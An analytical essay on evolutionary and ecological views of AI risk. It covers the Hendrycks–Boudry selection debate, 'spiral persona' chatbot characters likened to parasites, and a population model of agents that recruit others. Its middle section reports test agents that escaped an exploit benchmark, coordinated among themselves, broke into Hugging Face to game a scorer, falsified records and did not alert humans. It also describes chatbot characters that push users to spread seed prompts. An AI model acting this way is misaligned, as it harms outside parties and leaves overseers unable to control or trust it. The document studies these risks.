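Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, revised this in *BFF*. The earlier method detected a self-copying program only after it had spread, so they built a test that detects one as soon as it appears. With interacting programs, they checked 5 million programs on average before finding the first. They needed 29 million when they generated programs completely at random, but only about 94,000 when they made useful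 instructions more common. Random variation can therefore find a self-copying program quickly in the right conditions, but the program can spread only if it can overwrite others.

So an AI system that can copy itself will evolve only if it has somewhere to put the copies and the copies differ in ways that affect how well they spread.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will have no motivation to cooperate with people.

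To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many systems, they differ, some are more successful than others, and developers copy the features of successful ones. This is fairly easy to accept, but it is harder to show that selection will overpower what developers intend.

Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI because companies compete. In his scenario, a company checks its agent's work carefully at first, then stops because the checks cost money and haven't led to a correction in months. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that refuse. Eventually AI systems develop new AI systems, and many generations can pass before people have time to react.

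The second premise depends on what helps an agent to spread. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Selfish agents can therefore spread without anyone designing or wanting them. A few responsible developers would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs.

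We can check this reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose two agents are offered 100 jobs worth 1 point each, and five of the jobs require breaking the law. The lawful agent refuses those five and earns 95 points. The other agent does all 100 jobs but loses 20 points each time someone catches it breaking the law.

| Chance of being caught | Lawful agent | Agent that breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
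| 2 percent | 95 | 98 |
| 5 percent | 95 | 95 |
| 10 percent | 95 | 90 |

Breaking the law therefore benefits an agent only if enforcement is weak. Hendrycks could reply that a clever agent would obey whenever it was likely to be caught, so it would never do worse than the lawful one. This reply is good if customers care only about results, but it fails if they refuse to buy an agent they know will break the law when it is unlikely to be caught.

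Selection can also favour cooperation. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to help them in return. Hendrycks argues that neither mechanism is likely to make AI systems cooperate with humans once the systems surpass humans in every area of thought.

If both premises are true, advanced AI could act like an invasive species, which people bring to a new place where it spreads and harms the species already there. In 1935, people released cane toads in Australia to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread widely and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them, though neither the toads nor the people who released them intended this.

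However, the toads spread by breeding, while AI systems spread mainly because companies build them and pay to run them. The comparison would fit much better if AI systems could copy themselves and obtain their own computing power.

### The reply from domestication

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), is probably the strongest reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that we can infer very little from this about which traits will spread.

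Dog breeding meets all three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies inherit some of their parents' temperament, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI is subject to natural selection. But he needs the narrower meaning, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, to show that natural selection produces selfishness.

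Under one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing. Boudry and Friederich claim that such traits would come from what the selectors wanted, and that selfishness would therefore not arise by default.

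Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. But breeders developed crops for centuries without knowing about genes, although the crops were occasionally poisonous.

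Breeders can select only for what they can observe, and this is the reply's weakest point. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", but they do not apply it to AI. OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent a stranger's tokens. If a developer removes only the models it catches misbehaving, it will also favour models whose misbehaviour is hard to detect.

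Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that works out what its developers want and hides its real aims. They answer that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so such deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is true of deliberate deception, but a model could also leave an awkward fact out of its report by accident, and training could reward the omission even if the model had no aims to hide.

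People can also select for a harmful trait while looking for a useful one. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage an agent to work around restrictions, even if no developer wants it to. This is still domestication, because people choose what to reward, but it does not reliably produce a compliant agent.

### Where selection escapes human choice

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, and the copies varied, natural selection could favour those best at getting resources and avoiding removal. The philosophers call this going feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

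*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that falls between domestication and going feral. The researchers started with about 524,000 random programs, each 32 characters long, and tested whether each could calculate a particular formula. Programs that passed were always eligible to interact with another program, while those that failed had a 30 percent chance of being eligible. This rewarded useful programs, but a program still had to copy itself to spread.

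The first successful self-copying programs used all 32 characters for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the calculations, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later a more compact way of copying took over, which left room for other code, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew. Rewarding usefulness sped up this change considerably.

This gives each side some support. The researchers' reward did eventually favour useful programs, as breeding would. But as long as programs controlled their own copying, those that were good at copying themselves could spread at the expense of useful ones. The programs were tiny, however, and an AI company would probably intervene long before its useful systems disappeared.

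### How Boudry sees it in 2026

In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, Boudry replies to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Like Boudry, they distinguish breeding from evolution in an open environment, and they give Tierra as an example of open evolution. But they think some AI research is getting closer to it, and Boudry disagrees.

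Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people chose. The process is therefore still selective breeding, even though a machine writes the changes.

Müller and his colleagues object that nobody is in overall control when developers publish their models for anyone to copy and modify. Some users will select for models that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and this still counted as domestication. Different users also want different things, so they are unlikely to push every model in the same direction. He accepts that some of these models may do social harm, but attributes the harm to the people who select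 them.

That answer addresses whether the selection is blind, but it may not reassure the people affected. A model that people bred to be addictive can hurt its users just as much as one that became addictive by chance. The same applies to chatbot characters that spread from user to user, which some writers describe as parasites.

The critics also object that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which affects how easy the systems are to control, whereas breeders usually select animals for traits that don't, such as fur colour. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while the agents in the earlier sections could run code and spend money.

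Boudry also thinks it is too early to call current models deceptive. He says they mostly continue the story they are given, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will behave like a rogue AI. This does not easily explain the *ClashBench* agents, which had ordinary office and computing jobs but sometimes did not report that they had interfered with someone else's task.

He does take the possibility of feral AI seriously. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of the same essay, he describes natural selection as a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He considers this argument much less speculative than the one that intelligent systems will seek resources as a means to other goals. He expects some AI systems to eventually reproduce on their own, through an accident or because someone releases them, and he would ban such systems.

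Boudry agrees with Müller and his colleagues that feral systems would be hard to eliminate. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect attempt to delete AI systems could likewise leave those best at evading it. But he expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades.

The record of computer viruses is less comforting than he suggests. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because these programs replicate without variation. Some viruses alter their own code, but people designed them to. We can therefore learn little from decades of fighting viruses about a program that evolves new ways to evade removal.

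### What would count as evidence

A single incident cannot settle the dispute, since both sides expect some AI systems to misbehave. Measuring the same behaviour over several generations of models would be more useful. For example, researchers could track how often each new model makes changes its user has not authorised, and compare this with how many customers it gains.

Hendrycks's argument would gain support if models that overstepped more also sold better, rival developers copied whatever made them successful, and the rate of overstepping rose across the industry despite efforts to lower it. The domestication reply would gain support if customers moved to models that overstepped less and the rate kept falling in both ordinary use and published tests. If it fell only in tests, developers could be selecting models that behave well only when tested.

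To show that AI systems had gone feral, investigators would need to find copies running without their developers' supervision and making further copies. One model copying itself to another computer would be a serious security failure but not yet evolution, so investigators would also have to check whether the copies differed, whether later copies inherited the differences, and whether those differences made some versions spread faster.

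## Spiral personas: chatbot characters described as parasites

Text can spread between AI systems without any system copying itself, because people can copy the text. In 2025 many people reported online that their chatbot had woken up as a conscious being, and some of them posted texts that made other people's chatbots act the same way. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described the characters these chatbots adopted and judged most of them to be parasitic. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, used the biology of parasites to predict how the characters would change, and named late 2026 as the time to check the predictions.

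### What Lopez found

Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were getting people with AI-related psychosis to do. She read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She did this by hand because an AI assistant might have distorted the results.

Most of the people Lopez found did not seem psychotic. They were posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be self-aware and talked constantly about spirals and recursion. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas. They often signed their messages with alchemical symbols, and many used the word "ache" for what Lopez takes to be the lack of continuity between chats.

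Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model OpenAI released in May 2024. She suspects an update on 27 March caused the rise, because it was well under way by late April, when the extremely flattering version that people often blame came out.

In the typical case, a user reported in April that their chatbot had awakened. By May they were posting its manifestos, and their earlier interests had faded from their account. Some pairs then started a project, which happened in about 30 percent of cases according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez wrote in March 2026. The projects included:

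- **Seeds:** prompts designed to call up a Spiral Persona in someone else's chatbot.
- **Spores:** stored descriptions of one particular character, which let a user restore it in a new chat or in another company's model.
- **Evangelism:** forums, websites and manifestos, many of them openly meant to end up in the training data of later models.
- **Advocacy:** campaigns for AI rights, especially a right to memory.

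Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right sort of character.

She compares the relationship between user and character to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. Most cases looked parasitic to her, mainly because the character reinforced false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the user's importance. She considers psychosis the exception, and she thinks some of the relationships did the user no harm. Her best guess is that the harmful behaviour mostly emerged without anyone planning it, and that the characters were not usually malicious.

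### How far this evidence goes

Lopez searched for cases of this pattern, so her reading cannot show how common it was among chatbot users in general. She lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she did not check how common they are among similar Reddit users whose chatbots never awakened, so we cannot tell how much they raise the risk.

The harm is even harder to establish. When a commenter asked what the users' delusions were, Lopez replied that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers, and that many cases seemed borderline. She had tried writing that most instances were harmless and found she could not honestly say so. But she would need evidence that most of these users ended up worse off to show that most cases are parasitic, and public posts rarely contain it.

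There is better evidence that some people came to harm. One commenter on Lopez's post describes an episode from April to late June in which he barely ate or slept, believed the AI was connected directly to his brain, and broke his arm skateboarding without feeling pain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. In another case, the user created a mystical system themselves while writing stories with the chatbot. Lopez had few transcripts, so she could seldom tell whether the user or the chatbot had introduced an idea.

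Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. Her evidence is that users were upset to find their "insights" in other people's posts. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) objects that the chatbots had learned from largely the same text and that users were also copying each other's posts. It suggests training two otherwise identical models, only one of which has seen writing about spirals.

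Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but a simpler version is possible with older models. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech article based on reporting by The Verge, says that people can lead almost any model into a similar state, including Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024. So a model doesn't need training data about Spiral Personas to play one, though the user may supply some of the themes.

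### Fewer cases after GPT-4o

Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian report that also draws on The Verge. Her original post says ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users at the time, so that would be roughly one case per 19,000 users.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested, and that within days the company agreed to keep the old model available to paying customers. CivAI reports that by March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals.

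OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). SMARTmania reports that many spiral accounts then went silent, but that about half are still active. This figure may come from the same count as CivAI's, in which case nobody has measured the effect of the final removal.

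We would expect this fall if GPT-4o was causing the cases. But people also lose interest in most things they take up, and in August 2025 the model was unavailable for only a few days. It would help to know how quickly accounts were going quiet in the weeks before the withdrawal, and how many new ones appeared afterwards. Lopez mentions new cases after 7 August but doesn't count them.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in conversations with simulated or scripted delusional content, gives more direct evidence that the model matters.

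Its reviewers noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told one user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 calmed a user down and avoided such claims. But GPT-5 was not reliable either. In another conversation, it kept entertaining ideas that a reviewer thought it could have shut down.

### What the parasite would be

To apply the biology, Douglas first has to identify the replicator. A replicator is something, such as a gene, whose copies vary, so that some variants become more common than others. In Tierra it was the program. For spiral personas, Douglas says it is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and he considers this pattern the parasite. He treats the character that reappears in each new chat as a symptom. He compares the pattern to a virus because it cannot move or act without a host.

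A character can be kind while the pattern behind it does harm. Suppose one character tells its user that it dreads being deleted, and another doesn't mind. The first user is moved and posts the character's seed so that others can keep it alive, while the second user posts nothing. After many rounds like this, most of the seeds in circulation will produce characters that dread deletion. These characters need not be lying, and asking them about their intentions would tell us nothing about how the pattern spreads. Douglas concludes that a character's good intentions are no reason to stop being careful, but not that people should ignore what it says about itself.

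The argument works only if new seeds resemble the old ones, which is Lewontin's condition of inheritance. A commenter on Lopez's post doubts that they do, and suggests a comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already fold that way. Similarly, a seed might just trigger something the model already tends to do. Douglas says in a footnote that prions are arguably the better analogy. This is a bigger concession than he suggests, because selection has little to act on if most of a seed's details disappear when the next character writes its own seed.

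*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between language models, has some evidence on this. Affected models talked about resonance, persistence and an inevitable convergence, which seemed mostly unrelated to the idea being spread. This resembles how a prion spreads, but the prompts that started the spread also contained these themes, so the models may have been copying them quite faithfully. A clearer test would be to change one detail of a seed, have each new character write the next seed, and count how many rounds the detail survives.

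### How much harm helps a parasite spread

Virulence is how much harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that takes more from its host can often produce more offspring, but if it kills the host too soon, it loses the chance to spread. Douglas describes this trade-off in words. The standard formula is:

R0 = b(v) / (m + v)

R0 is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when nobody else has the parasite. An infected host infects others at the rate b, which depends on the virulence v. Infected hosts are lost at the rate m for reasons unrelated to the parasite, and at the extra rate v because of the harm it does. An infection therefore lasts 1/(m + v) on average, and multiplying that by b gives R0.

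Suppose b is the square root of v, so that greater virulence helps the parasite spread, but with diminishing returns. Setting the derivative of R0 to zero gives m + v = 2v, so the virulence that maximises R0 is v = m. The table shows R0 for two values of m, with all rates per month.

| Virulence v | R0 when m = 0.1 | R0 when m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.12 |
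| 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Doubling m doubles the best virulence, from 0.1 to 0.2. A parasite gains little by sparing a host that it will soon lose anyway.

For a Spiral Persona, m could be the rate at which users stop posting for reasons unrelated to the character's effects, such as boredom, a cancelled subscription, a Reddit ban or OpenAI retiring the model. Then v would be the rate at which the character's effects end the posting, for instance because the user is hospitalised or a relative steps in.

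On this reading, retiring models and banning accounts both raise m, which favours patterns that exploit their users harder in the time available. But raising m also lowers R0 for every pattern. In this example, once m is above 0.25, even the best-adapted pattern infects fewer than one new host per host and dies out.

All of this depends on how b changes with v, which nobody has measured for chatbots. If harming users did nothing to help a pattern spread, the best virulence for the pattern would be zero. If b rose in direct proportion to v, more harm would always help it spread. v covers only harm that stops a user from spreading the pattern. Someone who loses all their friends and posts twice as often adds nothing to v, so users can suffer a good deal even when v is low.

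Douglas expects different routes of spread to allow different amounts of harm.

| Route | Example | Harm to users that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationship | A user talks to one character for months | Low, because the pattern needs the user to keep coming back |
| Posting online | A user shares seeds on Reddit | Higher, as long as the user can still post |
| Training data | A later model learns from a user's manifesto | Potentially the highest, because the text outlasts the user's involvement |
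| AI to AI | Two characters exchange messages | Uncertain, because nothing selects against harming people |

The formula doesn't cover the training-data route as it stands, since it counts only the spread that happens while the host is still active.

### Douglas's four predictions

Douglas made four predictions:

1. Distinct strains will appear, each suited to one route of spread.
2. Behaviour that helps the pattern spread, such as asking for continuity or sharing seeds, will stay stable, while imagery such as spirals will change.
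3. If AI companies suppress the pattern, versions that evade the suppression will appear within months.
4. Cases will divide into very mild and severe ones, with fewer in between.

Douglas considers the first prediction the easiest to falsify. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if single characters used several routes, that would count against the comparison with parasites. The little evidence available does count against it. SMARTmania describes thousands of conversations, across models from different companies, that ended in the same vocabulary and the same goal. CivAI quotes a plan from two characters' coded exchange that called for three posts a day on X, one a day on Reddit and two a week on Medium, which is the kind of mixing Douglas described. However, both articles look back mainly at 2025, and nobody appears to have sorted later accounts by route. Douglas also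 warned that strains would take longer to separate if the population stayed small, and it seems to have shrunk. But he accepted that the comparison would then be of little use for prediction.

The prediction about imagery has done no better. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that these communities are converging on shared images centred on the spiral, though it cites Lopez for this and so isn't fully independent of her. Other movements do use other images. The Link's opinion piece *Social (Cult)ure* describes Robotheism, whose followers use "sacred prompts" to awaken their AI and call themselves "spark bearers". Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seem to have started a religion called Crustafarianism, which uses lobster imagery (Hyde, *Prophet bots*, 2026).

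These would support Douglas's prediction if they had descended from the spiral pattern and changed their imagery. If they began separately, they show only that chatbots and their users tend to produce religions. Douglas also acknowledged that spirals might help the pattern spread because of what people associate with them, so the prediction is hard to disprove.

The prediction that these characters will evade countermeasures is largely untested. Their coded conversations and messages in symbols date from 2025, before any known effort to block them, so they weren't a response to one. Newer models are more cautious about the spiral state but not immune to it, according to Știrile ProTV. Confirming the prediction would require finding a version that appeared after a particular countermeasure and spread because it got past that measure. A version that hid perfectly would leave no evidence, so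 a lack of sightings can't refute the prediction.

Nobody has published a measure of severity over time that could test the predicted split between mild and severe cases. Such a measure could also mislead, because people in contented private relationships with a chatbot have little reason to report them, while the worst cases end up in court, as with the wrongful-death lawsuits that Small says mention GPT-4o. The data would therefore show few cases in between, whether or not few existed. Douglas was particularly unsure of this prediction, and he pointed out that mild cases are easy to undercount.

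### Explanations that don't need a parasite

The main alternative explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. It doesn't require text to spread from one person to another. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who update their beliefs perfectly rationally while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Some of these users still become confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to facts didn't eliminate the problem, presumably because it could still choose facts that suited the user. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic didn't eliminate it either.

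A commenter replying to Douglas applies the same idea to spirals. Training data contains much vaguely spiritual writing, and some people respond to it very strongly. A model trained for engagement or approval could learn to produce such writing when a conversation is already heading that way, and then to steer conversations towards it. On this view, the seeds and secret codes are decoration borrowed from science fiction. The commenter's best evidence is that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

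That evidence favours sycophancy less than it seems to. Diseases also decline when susceptible hosts become scarce, and GPT-4o may have been the most susceptible model. Looking at how new cases start would separate the two explanations. If people who have never seen a seed are as likely to get a Spiral Persona as people who have, copying contributes little to the spread.

Another explanation is that users act on their own motives. Commenting on Lopez's post, nostalgebraist points out that anyone who believed a sentient being was in trouble might well post strange texts to help it. That would be misguided altruism, and he thinks calling it parasitism is like describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replies that the host's motives don't matter, since an ant infected by the *Cordyceps* fungus would still have a parasite even if it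 felt happy and wanted to share the feeling.

Lopez is right that a parasite can have a willing host. But nostalgebraist makes another point, which affects Douglas's argument more than hers. To predict which texts will spread, we need to know why people choose to pass them on, which depends on what they believe and feel. The formula represents the answer as b, but it can't be used to work out what b is.

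Finally, the cases may be so rare that spreading isn't needed to explain them. With 190 million people using ChatGPT every day, something that happens to one user in 19,000 will produce 10,000 cases even if no case influences another. Brinsa (2026), also relaying The Verge, notes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement.

The share of cases that were copied puts a rough limit on the spread. One earlier case set off each copied case, so over a whole outbreak this share equals the average number of new cases that each case causes. If 2,000 out of 10,000 users had started from someone else's seed, each case would have led to 0.2 others on average. A pattern needs an average of at least 1 to keep going without new spontaneous cases.

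The real share is unknown. In the few transcripts Lopez found, users had often started with a seed, but CivAI says the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. If most cases were spontaneous, the average was below 0.5, and spread from user to user could not have sustained the pattern. It could still return through the training data of later models, which this count leaves out.

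## The attack on Hugging Face and a population model of AI agents

A pattern that spreads between chatbot users dies out unless each case leads to at least one more. Similarly, a group of AI agents that could bring in new agents would grow only if it gained members faster than it lost them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue in *Ecology of AI Agents* that cooperation could make the outcome depend on the group's size, so that a small group would shrink while a large group of the same agents would grow.

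They published this in October, three months after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale even when their developer intends them to work alone. It is much weaker evidence about population growth, because OpenAI had started all the agents itself.

### The test and the message board

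OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions did not allow any other method. But some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give access to the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible for this reason.

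OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July 2026. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

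By then the agents had left the test environment. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents downloaded source code and other information from Hugging Face, and did much of the work within 13 hours. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped by then, because a large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know.

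About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI had trained the research model to be more persistent than many other models and to work more collaboratively with other agents. The agents may therefore have cooperated because of this training, even though they were never supposed to meet.

### What the agents wanted

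In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the investigation he helped carry out, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flag and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

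The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers (an agent could have several reasons). METR's list of reasons does not include a wish to harm Hugging Face.

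The agents entered Hugging Face's systems only to learn how the scorer worked. If they had been certain to learn this anyway, they would have had no reason to enter. They gained nothing from the company's loss of control over its private code and data except a chance to read the information they were looking for.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tasks. This is accurate about OpenAI's intentions, since nobody there asked for an attack. But the agents chose the intrusion, so it would be misleading to call it a side effect. A real side effect occurred a few days earlier, on 4 July, when agents in previous runs used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it went down, which did not help them.

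Many of the agents also knew that the attack was unauthorised. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it would be manipulative. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

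The agents were much more considerate towards each other. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that is selfish towards people, in Hendrycks's sense, can still make sacrifices for other agents, so we cannot count on generosity between agents to protect anyone else.

### How much the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and records of about 1,300 agent runs. Most of the records were far too long for a person to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation. METR says that the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

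This matters most for the evidence about motives. One AI system produced the figure of 97 out of 100 by classifying what other AI systems wrote while reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. About 7 percent of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, some of which the company had switched off for the tests.

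METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were affected by concern that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The basic outline is the most reliable part of the account because the messages, the agents' records and Hugging Face's timeline all support it.

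### The Allee effect

In the Lotka-Volterra model, every extra member of a population slows the growth of the rest. But animals can also benefit from company. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water containing toxic silver survived longer in groups than alone.

Ecologists say a population shows an Allee effect when it grows faster per member as it gets larger. In the weak form, a small population grows slowly but still grows. In the strong form, a population below a certain size dies out, perhaps because its members can't find mates or defend themselves. The goldfish experiment shows only that company can help individuals, not that there is such a threshold.

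*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also draws on ecology, deriving three indicators of AI risk from population and ecosystem models. Crawley and Tanaka focus on the strong Allee effect. They call their model a toy theory and do not offer it as a precise prediction.

### Growth without cooperation

The model describes a population of AI agents that repeatedly try to add more agents, and uses these quantities:

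- **N** is the number of agents in the population.
- **τ** (tau) is the average time that one attempt takes.
- **μ** (mu) is the fraction of agents that the population loses during that time, for example because someone shuts them down.
- **κ** (kappa) is the number of agents that a successful attempt adds for each agent taking part.
- **q** is the chance that an attempt by a single agent succeeds.
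- **p(N)** is the chance that a joint attempt by all N agents succeeds.

Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it is active and can help add others. An agent that was already running counts as an addition if existing members recruit it.

Suppose first that every agent works alone. In each interval of length τ, the N agents make N attempts, a fraction q of them succeed, and each success adds κ agents. The population therefore gains κqN agents and loses μN:

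τ × dN/dt = κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. N multiplies both the gains and the losses, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

For example, let κ be 1, μ be 0.2 and q be 0.1. A population of 1,000 gains about 100 agents per interval and loses 200, while a population of 10 gains about one and loses two. Both shrink by 10 percent per interval, so starting with more agents only prolongs the decline.

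### Growth with cooperation

Now suppose that all N agents work together on one attempt in each interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ agents for every existing member, or κN in total:

τ × dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Since p(N) can rise with N, a population may now shrink when it is small and grow when it is large.

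We can also divide the gains by the losses, which gives κp(N)/μ. Like R0 for a parasite, this ratio must exceed 1 for the population to grow. But a parasite's spread normally slows as it runs out of new hosts, whereas in this model growth per member speeds up as the population gets larger.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They make three assumptions:

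- If each action leads to B further options on average, searching one level deeper takes about B times as much work.
- Each extra level of search solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail.
- N agents do N times as much useful work as one agent.

Multiplying the population by B therefore pays for one more level of search, which cuts the chance of failure by a fixed proportion. It follows that each doubling of the population also cuts the chance of failure by a fixed proportion. If a laboratory has tested a group of N_ref agents and found that it succeeds with probability p_ref, then:

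1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

The exponent β (beta) measures how much the population gains from having more members. Doubling N multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β), so a β of 0.035 means each doubling removes about 2.4 percent of the remaining failures.

At the threshold, N_crit, the chance of success equals p_crit. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

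The threshold exists only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the population shrinks even if every attempt succeeds.

### A worked example

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 percent of the time. The population needs a success rate of 20 percent to replace its losses, and β is 0.035.

1. The ratio of the two failure rates is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125.
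2. The exponent is 1/0.035, or about 28.6.
3. Raising 1.125 to the power 28.6 gives about 28.9.
4. The threshold is 16 × 28.9, or about 463 agents.

The laboratory would see a shrinking population and might conclude that the agents were safe. The table shows what would happen to larger populations of the same agents if κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
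|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0 percent | −10.0 percent |
| 100 | 15.6 percent | −4.4 percent |
| 463 | 20.0 percent | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 percent | +2.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 28.2 percent | +8.2 percent |

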